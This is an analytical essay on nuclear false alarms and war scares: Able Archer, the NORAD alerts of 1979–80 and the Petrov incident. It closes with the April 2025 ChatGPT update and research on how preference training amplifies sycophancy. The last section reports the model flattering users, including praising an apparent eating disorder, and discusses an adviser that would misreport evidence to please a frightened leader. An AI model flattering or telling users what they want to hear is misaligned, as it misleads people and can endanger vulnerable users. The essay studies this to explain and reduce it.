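The Politburo's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a war scare among the top leaders. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Andropov was too ill to attend the meeting, and his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his bedside.

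A leadership that expected a nuclear strike within days would very probably have met, so this is strong evidence that the top leaders were not afraid of one. It is weaker evidence about the commanders who ordered the alert, because allied reports cannot show what the Soviet General Staff thought, and retired generals may prefer not to remember being frightened. Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and so could not have caused a panic. That is a good argument about RYAN's computer system, but officers abroad were already sending in reports.

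Both camps use testimony from Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces. In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), he says he never got close to launching his weapons. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was not really planning a nuclear strike.

Torigian's *Article Review 1024* (2021) largely accepts Miles's case and takes it as a warning against judging Moscow from American documents. He also cautions against concluding that nuclear peace is robust. If no top Soviet leader expected an attack, Able Archer did not test how those leaders would behave when they did expect one.

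### Dates and missing files

Part of the dispute is about when the alert ended. Miles says the Soviets lifted it on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared an attack under cover of the exercise would hardly have lifted the alert then. The Board says the flying ban lasted until 10 November and the alert ended by the 11th. Perroots recalled American photographs from about 9 November that showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert, which fits the later date better.

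The start of the exercise is disputed too. The British report dates it from 2 to 11 November, Perroots says it began on the 3rd, and the Board and Miles both give 7 to 11 November. In a letter reprinted as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), Jones cites a US Air Force report from the time as evidence against the British dates. If the main exercise began on the 7th, the Soviets armed their aircraft days beforehand, which looks more like a planned precaution than a panic over something they had just overheard.

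The most useful missing document is the Soviet order for the alert, especially if it gave a reason. Records of what the same air units did during Able Archer in 1981 and 1982 would also help. The Board called the 1983 reaction unprecedented, but it could compare only what American intelligence had noticed each year. If Soviet crews had loaded nuclear weapons every November without being noticed, doing so in 1983 would be weak evidence of unusual fear.

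In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages, including Perroots's letter and the CIA's reply, from the online version of its official history. The National Security Archive published copies that November. The most likely account, on the available evidence, is that some Soviet commanders took serious precautions against an attack that the political leaders did not expect.

### What Washington did not want to believe

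American intelligence did not have a full picture of the Soviet reaction until weeks after the exercise. In May 1984 its analysts wrote in a joint assessment, a Special National Intelligence Estimate, that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. They thought the talk of war was mainly propaganda and that each Soviet military measure could be fully explained on its own. A second estimate in August repeated the judgment almost word for word.

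The Board criticised both estimates for claiming more than the analysts knew. The May estimate admitted having too little information about the Soviet leadership's state of mind, and it did not examine in detail how Moscow viewed recent NATO exercises. It argued that Moscow could not have feared an attack because the Soviets had alerted only some of their air units. But analysts had apparently assumed that a unit's readiness was unchanged when they had no information about it.

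Explaining the measures one by one also threw away information. Suppose a frightened government is one and a half times as likely as a calm one to take each of six measures. Each measure alone is weak evidence of fear, but together they would multiply the odds of real fear by about 11 if they were independent. They probably were not independent, so 11 is too high, but treating all six as worthless is a mistake. RYAN's reports carried the opposite risk of making many weak signs look like a strong case.

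Like other Americans, the analysts knew their government was not planning a first strike. That belief was comfortable, and it made it hard for them to imagine that anyone thought otherwise. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the Board he had struggled to believe the Soviets could fear a first strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. When British diplomats raised the alarm in early 1984, a State Department official gave his superior a sceptical briefing designed, he said, to "discourage the British". The shared assumption was enough to make officials discount Soviet fears, and the Board does not accuse anyone of flattering the president.

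Some officials did object. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a list of warning signs and argued that several were too expensive to be just for show. For example, the Soviet army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest. A government that is only pretending to be afraid is less likely to take such expensive steps, so they are better evidence than speeches. Reagan found the list "really scary". The official responsible for warning also objected to the August draft, but procedure kept his comments out of the estimate, so he had to send its drafter a separate memo.

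If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates reached the correct conclusion. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the one in May, said later that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". The Board accepted that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation. Its criticism, which holds whichever historians are right about Moscow, was that the estimates should also have given rough odds for each explanation and said how bad it would be to reject the right one. A 20% chance that Moscow was truly afraid might have justified changing how NATO ran its exercises, even though bluster was more likely.

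Reagan seems to have taken the Soviet fear of an attack seriously before his analysts did. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended it. Torigian notes that this belief helped lead him to seek steadier relations with Moscow, so it was useful even if Soviet leaders did not actually fear an attack.

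### Perroots's advice

On the morning of 5 November, Perroots read the report about the aircraft in East Germany. He told General Billy Minter, commander of US Air Forces in Europe, that the activity was unusual but probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the alert level of his real forces, some of which were already simulating an alert for the exercise. Perroots said there was too little evidence to justify it and advised watching the situation carefully.

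When he made his decision, he did not know about the flying ban or the nuclear preparations in Poland, which he learned of in December. In 1989 he wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". According to the CIA's summary of his view, he thought he had made the correct judgment for the wrong reasons.

Those descriptions give him slightly too little credit, because he had found a plausible cause for what he saw and declined to recommend a dangerous step on thin evidence. He was also lucky not to have the missing reports, which would have made the Soviet activity look more threatening without explaining it. A force that is about to attack and one that fears an attack both arm their aircraft, so the evidence could hardly distinguish the two cases. An American alert would have been a sensible precaution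 against an attacker, but a frightened opponent could have taken it as proof that the attack was coming. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts in Moscow had predicted that the West would strike from an alert stage called State Orange, which American forces were simulating that day.

### What advisers could have changed

Gordievsky's telegram, if it existed, shows how an adviser could have confirmed Moscow's fear of an attack. In it, Moscow told its officers that American bases were on alert and asked them to look for signs of an attack. The bases had an ordinary reason to be careful, because the Beirut bombing had happened only weeks earlier. An officer who reported extra guards at a gate would have been telling the truth, but the report would have seemed to confirm what Moscow already suspected.

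Nobody has shown that such a report reached Andropov or affected a military decision. The telegram cannot have caused the air alert, because the alert began about six days earlier.

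## The NORAD false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a computer test appeared on screens at American command posts as a mass Soviet missile attack. Officers doubted the warning within about a minute and dismissed it within eight minutes, because the satellites and radars that should detect a real attack showed nothing.

The warning came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation with its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers processed data from sensors around the world and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon's and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

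### Eight minutes

The fullest official account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. It is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski.

The alarm began when a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400, of which more than 200 seemed to come from submarines. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid.

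Within 60 seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began finding inconsistencies after about a minute. The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Pentagon's duty director called a threat assessment conference, an emergency call that brings in senior officers, and its participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Foundation says it took eight minutes for NORAD to assess that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

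By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command post, a converted Boeing 747, had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that nuclear bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown's memo says that nobody ordered any increased alert for them. Brown's version is probably more accurate, because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the records, but he also had a reason to defend the warning system. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, was unimpressed with the explanation, calling it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" in a note quoted in the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

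### How a test reached the live screens

According to the U.S. Space Force, the false alarm began with a scheduled test of new warning software, which simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system. How the simulation reached the live display is still unclear. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives the popular explanation, that a training tape was loaded into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because the test software's data moved "inexplicably" into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. After a formal inquiry, he still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

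The accident was possible because NORAD was testing software on the system it used to watch for attacks. Its officials had recognised the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

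GAO blamed the long delays in NORAD's computer program on fragmented management and on an order to use standard military computers that were inadequate for the job. It found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the false alarms, which it attributed to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

### A check with its own inputs

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report for the Senate Armed Services Committee, that the warning system used two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. Something hot on the Earth's surface could resemble a missile in satellite data but would not show up as one on radar.

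Some sensor data went straight to the command posts without passing through NORAD's computers, so an officer at the Strategic Air Command could compare it with NORAD's processed picture. By 1980 these direct feeds came from the satellites and the newest coastal radars, while other radars still reported only to NORAD. In November 1979 the test data entered at NORAD and did not reach the direct feeds. NORAD's display showed hundreds of missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none.

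Comparing the screens with one another would not have helped, because they all showed the output of one computer system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the attack appeared at several command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. If a warning from that system has a likelihood ratio of 9, it should raise an officer's estimate of the chance of attack from 10% to 50%, however many screens display it. An officer who counted three matching screens as three separate warnings would arrive at nearly 99%.

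A second source is a useful check only if it does not share the input that caused the error. Two chatbots that have read the same false news story are like two screens connected to one computer. The direct feeds would also have failed as a check if the test had fed simulated signals into the sensors. In a similar but smaller incident in March 1980, engineers were testing a new radar site with simulated missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that the system mistook one for a real target. The site was not yet in operation, so the detection did not count as a valid warning.

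When satellites and radars show no missiles, that is strong evidence against an attack only if they are known to be working, because a broken sensor also shows nothing. Suppose the working satellites and radars would together miss a mass attack only once in a thousand times, and would almost always show nothing when there was no attack. An officer who put the chance of an attack at 50% after seeing NORAD's display should lower it to about 0.1% if those sensors show nothing.

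### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD had three more false alarms, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screen showed nothing unusual because its data arrived by another route, as Brown told Carter in the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD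 had confirmed there was no threat. On 6 June the false warnings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

These warnings were easier to recognise as false than the one in November. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different figures. The November test simulated a realistic attack, so the lack of sensor detections probably mattered more in that case.

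NORAD took the missile counts out of its line checks and installed a screen showing what it was sending to everyone else. The Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. It changed this rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judge whether an attack is happening to remain separate from those who respond to it, though they admitted the question had received little formal study.

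The senators concluded that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the country close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' judgment fits the known facts better, since nobody had ordered an attack and crews could switch their engines off again. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

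### The call to Brzezinski

The National Security Archive quotes a well-known story about these alarms from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House security staff. Odom woke Brzezinski with a phone call at three in the morning to say that the Soviets had launched some 250 missiles, then called again to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour.

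The National Security Archive and Inter Press Service date the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), an essay nearly identical to the Inter Press Service one, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, but most of the other details fit June better. The June alarm began before 3 a.m. and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 200 missiles from submarines and later 2,020 from another source, a total close to Gates's 2,200. Odom wrote that he had "monitored the call last night" during the June alarm and found it "eerie".

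The November alarm was over in minutes. UPI (2019) also places it at 3 a.m., but the press report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) says only that it came in the morning. The press report adds that officers had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials.

A third candidate is 3 October 1979. At 4 a.m. that day, the Pentagon brought Odom into a conference call about a single missile apparently heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the rules called for a wider conference that would have included Brzezinski. Odom found the experience "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Gates or Brzezinski may have merged several alarms in memory. June 1980 is the most likely date for the call to Brzezinski, but his *Missile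 Warning Incident*, a memo he sent Carter the day after that alarm, does not mention a call.

### How much fear mattered

A leader's fear seems to have played almost no part in the November alarm. The simulated attack would have looked the same whatever anyone in Washington believed, and Carter heard of it only later. He wrote on Brown's memo, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

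The officers also had reasons to be sceptical. NORAD later told Senator Hart that its officials had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's confidence that an attack was under way had been "no" each time. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, and none of the detections turned out to be an attack. Unlike Moscow's RYAN officers, they had seen enough false alarms to doubt a new warning, and they had sensor data that could count against it.

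The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, expressed fear in a letter to Carter, writing that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow could hardly be blamed for worrying, and was disturbed by American "complacency" about false alerts. In 1984, American analysts again explained Soviet fear as propaganda.

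### The same screens during a crisis

The sensors would have shown just as little in a crisis, but the officers might have started from a much higher estimate. Suppose the display had left an officer 99% sure of an attack. If the sensors miss one mass attack in a thousand, seeing nothing on them would lower that estimate to about 9%. This is still above the 5% threshold for someone who thinks missing an attack is twenty times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

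A frightened officer might also trust the sensors less. If the enemy secretly blinded the sensors at the start of half of all real attacks, a lack of detections would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. It would lower an estimated 50% chance of attack to 33%, and a 99% chance to 98%. Brown's memo says that the satellites and radars were operating normally in November, but in a crisis officers might have wanted more proof of that before they relaxed.

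Real events could confuse the comparison. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles during training, and GAO reports that one appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States. If this had happened during the November test, the sensors would have detected a real launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan has raised the same possibility. He also thinks that in a period of serious tension, officials might have been more nervous and launched bombers or worse. Soviet commanders could then have responded to the American aircraft with real military activity that American sensors could detect. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 about such a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

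According to Gates, the president would also have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, about as long as officers took to dismiss the November alarm. After the June failures, Odom recommended to Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that Carter speed up work on a command system that could survive a large attack. A president could then respond when he chose instead of within "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

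Even in a crisis, the officers would probably have recognised the November display as false, since they could see within a minute that the sensor data did not match it. They might have taken longer to say so with confidence, and more forces might have moved in the meantime. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, did not lead to war. But the United States had not yet linked its warning systems into one computer network, or made launching its missiles while under attack a standard part of its war plans.

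## The Petrov incident of September 1983

Shortly after midnight one night in late September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the shift at the system's control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right but far from certain, and he had much less power over what happened next than he has in the popular story.

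### A satellite system nine months old

The Soviet military had formally accepted the system, named Oko ("eye"), only in December 1982. Its satellites followed long, looping orbits, and each could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the satellites looked along the edge of the planet, where a missile's hot exhaust would stand out against black space, because they could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface.

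Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Hoffman (2010), in *The Dead Hand*, a history based partly on interviews with Petrov, writes that the system went into service before it was ready and that staff had instructions to overlook its shortcomings for the time being. False alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American research and campaign group.

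A computer compared each bright object in the satellites' infrared data with the known pattern of a missile flare. The satellites also carried an optical telescope as a backup, but its pictures were so dim that the operators had to sit in a dark room for two hours before they could use them.

At 12:15 a.m. a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning's reliability as high. Petrov ordered a full check of the system, which would take ten minutes. Before it was finished he phoned the duty officer at headquarters and said that this was a false alarm. The officer answered "Got it" and did not ask why. Petrov was still holding the phone when the system reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". He told the officer again that the alarm was false. (Hoffman's timeline puts this early on 27 September,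 while most accounts give the 26th.)

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellites looked along the Earth's edge, which should have protected them from reflected sunlight because the light weakened as it passed through a great deal of air. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could have reflected intense sunlight into the infrared sensor. As more clouds caught the sun, the computer would have counted more launches.

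Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits the other evidence. An official commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a satellite over the Atlantic, which gave it a second angle on the missile fields.

### Five missiles, in odds

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The United States had a thousand long-range missiles at the bases on his map, and he had been trained to expect a massive strike.

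Suppose that in 1% of all-out attacks, the satellites would miss nearly everything and show only a handful of launches. The system had been in service for about 300 nights, and according to Hoffman it had never before produced a warning like this one, so a rough guess for the false alarm rate is one night in 300. Such a warning is therefore three times as likely in an all-out attack as on a quiet night, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. A leader who had put the chance of an all-out attack at 10% should have raised it to 25%. Petrov, who did not believe the superpowers would go to war, might have started at one in 100,000 and moved to three in 100,000.

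A report of hundreds of launches would have been much stronger evidence of an attack. If the system would show that many in 90% of all-out attacks and by mistake on one night in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is 9,000, and the same leader's estimate of the probability of an attack should have risen from 10% to 99.9%.

The missile count was less informative in the first minute or two, because a large attack might also begin with a few launches. It became better evidence of a false alarm the longer it stayed at five.

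Petrov also had no confirmation from ground radar. *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), an Associated Press interview in The Times of Israel, lists this as one of the facts behind his decision. But when he made his reports, the lack of confirmation was very little evidence of a false alarm. The missiles would have taken about 35 minutes to arrive, and Hoffman writes that the radars might see them only in the last seven to ten. For the first 25 minutes or so, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 1.

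The telescope was more useful because, although it was on the same satellite, people looked at its pictures directly, so a fault in the computer's software could not affect what they saw. They saw no missile. If they would have spotted a real launch by then 70% of the time, their failure to see one has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which would bring the frightened leader's estimate back down from 25% to 9%.

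His third reason was that he distrusted the system. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he adds that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he doubted any could under those conditions. The checks probably all used the same infrared data, so a reflection that closely resembled a missile's flare could have passed them all.

### Who could have started a war

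Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the alarm apparently went up automatically, all the way to the General Staff. Petrov's assessment followed through the same chain. In the popular version, Petrov prevented a Soviet launch by keeping the alarm from his superiors. The BBC article says that he decided not to report it, but also describes him phoning headquarters to report a malfunction.

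The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff stood above Petrov's own. If all three had believed the alarm, the General Staff would have called the country's top leaders. In Podvig's account, the leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, told the Associated Press that they would have waited for radar confirmation. In both accounts, the leaders would not have launched on the satellite warning alone.

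Earlier errors support this. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data to impress a visiting party official, and a false warning of a Chinese missile attack reached every higher command centre. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on as real. Perhaps some would have, but the officers in these earlier cases were able to doubt a machine.

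Podvig concludes that the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". He puts it more strongly in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025): "Nobody would've pressed the button." His case rests mainly on how the procedures were meant to work, and he acknowledges that documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are almost nonexistent. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. There is no evidence that senior commanders believed the alarm, but this means less than it seems to because so few records of any kind are available. Even so, a launch that night was very unlikely.

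The alarm is well attested, since General Yury Votintsev, Petrov's commanding officer, was the first to reveal it. The only source for what Petrov was thinking is Petrov himself, speaking years later. He told Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", as quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). In later interviews he gave more weight to the radar or to the suspicious strength of the alert. Accounts also differ on the order of events. If he first reported a false alarm after a single launch, as in Hoffman's book, his famous remark about five missiles can explain only his second report. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account and thinks his call took courage, because the system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment. Both judgments seem fair, but people tend to make their reasons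 tidier when they have told a story many times.

### Good judgment or a lucky prior

Petrov can be seen as a man with sound expectations who overruled a faulty machine. He knew roughly what an all-out attack should look like, noticed that the display didn't match, checked the telescope and considered the system's record. He was looking for evidence that the alarm was false, while KGB officers working on RYAN were collecting signs of an attack.

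A less flattering view is that Petrov expected peace and happened to be right. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have done equally well that night. Hoffman attributes Petrov's first report to gut instinct, and Petrov later put his confidence at 50-50.

Petrov's rule about five missiles would also have failed against a real limited strike. Suppose someone had thought there was a 1% chance that night of an attack with just a few missiles, and that the satellites would report five launches in half of such attacks. With a false alarm rate of one night in 300, the likelihood ratio is 150, so the alarm should have raised that person's estimate of a limited strike from 1% to about 60%. Someone who had started at one in a million would still have been almost sure that the alarm was false. The satellite data could not show which starting estimate was right, because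 the estimate depended on what the person believed about American plans.

The warning system's design reflected the same assumption Petrov made. Podvig's history of the system shows that it had to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and that its designers did not require it to catch isolated launches. The system did not cover submarine-launched missiles. A small strike might therefore not have triggered an alarm.

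Wrongly dismissing a small strike would also have done less harm than wrongly confirming a large one, at least under the Soviet plan to absorb an attack before retaliating. Leaders would have lost minutes to take shelter, but most of their missiles would have survived. Podvig notes that they might have assumed a single nuclear explosion was an accident and not retaliated.

Overall, the evidence favours the first view of Petrov's judgment, but his strongest argument covered only one kind of attack and would have misled him about some false alarms. PBS suggests that the sunlight could have looked like hundreds of launches, and that the Soviet Union might then have fired its missiles. Podvig's account of the procedures makes a Soviet launch doubtful, but Petrov would have lost his main reason to disbelieve the alarm. NORAD's officers had faced a false alarm of a large attack in 1979, but their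 other sensors could already detect a launch, while Petrov had a dim telescope image and radars that could not yet confirm one.

### What an AI adviser would have had to report

A survey experiment on how people respond to a machine's warning has since used Petrov's position as its model. An AI adviser in that position would have needed to compare the warning with what a real attack would produce. It would have reported that the satellites showed five launches from a force of a thousand missiles, while an all-out attack should show hundreds. It would have added that the telescope had found nothing, which was some evidence against an attack, and that the radars had also found nothing, which would not be evidence against one for another twenty minutes or so. A limited strike needed a separate estimate, because it would look like the same five launches.

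The adviser would also have needed to report how reliable the sensor was. The system was nine months old, and that night the satellite was picking up more than thirty objects of interest instead of the usual fifteen to twenty. According to Hoffman, it was also watching missile fields at dusk, and the operators knew that the light at that hour could confuse it. The "high reliability" rating came from the same computer as the warning, so it could not independently confirm it.

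These statements should be the same for every listener. Andropov and Petrov could reasonably have started from different estimates of the chance of war, but the likelihood ratio of the report was the same for both. A model that made the report of five launches sound more convincing to a frightened leader would be misreporting the evidence.

"False alarm" alone would not have been enough either, even though it was correct. The duty officer who answered "Got it" could not tell whether Petrov was 50% or 99% sure, or which new fact, such as a sixth launch or a sighting through the telescope, should change the assessment.

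An adviser can give a sensor's error rate only if someone has recorded the errors and given the adviser access to them. Petrov commanded a shift only about twice a month. He knew Oko's faults because on most days he worked in a nearby building as an analyst, dealing with glitches and adjusting the software. A model with access only to the control room's display would have had just five reported launches and a rating of "high reliability", and it should have reported to the commander that it could not verify the rating.

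## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and why models agree with their users

A language model's errors can depend on what its user believes, whereas a warning satellite's errors do not depend on what the officer watching it believes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT agree with its users so readily that the company withdrew it within days.

### Four days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April. Users soon noticed the difference. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes ChatGPT agreeing with them on all kinds of prompts, including ones that called for some pushback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating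 disorder.

OpenAI's staff watched the reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score that training uses to make some answers more likely and others less, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called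 this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up signal is a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

Users give an answer a thumbs-up soon after reading it, often long before events can show whether it was right. If the question is whether an attack is coming, the thumbs-up mostly measures whether the user liked the answer. Moscow's praise for RYAN reports likewise mostly measured whether Moscow liked them.

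### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it, but they might have liked it because it was more helpful or because it was more flattering, so their approval was very weak evidence against sycophancy.

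No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

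Afterwards OpenAI said it would test models for sycophancy before release and that behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, could block a launch even when users liked the model. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account of the update, OpenAI had promised to let users choose among several default personalities. That could help someone who wants blunt answers, but a frightened leader might choose an agreeable one.

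### How ratings become agreement

Developers usually build a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. If people tend to choose agreeable answers, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the chatbot agrees more.

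Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models tended to repeat a user's preferred answer and, according to *Are You Sure?* (2023), suggested that training on human preferences was responsible. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

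Raters are less reliable when they cannot easily tell which answer is right. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or persuasively agreed with the mistake. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error. For the hardest misconceptions, however, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Someone rating an assessment of an enemy's plans would have a harder task, because nobody yet has the right answer.

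Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how training amplifies a bias in the ratings. Their idealised version of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The answer's reward is r, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. In the simplest case, if all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd), where d is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

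The usual method of learning rewards sets d so that e^d equals the odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose raters pick it 55% of the time, which is odds of about 1.22, and the model originally agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.22, which raises agreement to 34%. With β at 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.22 five times, and the model agrees 54% of the time. With β at 10, it agrees 76% of the time. The same process can reduce sycophancy. If raters had picked the correction 55% of the time, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement from 30% to 14%.

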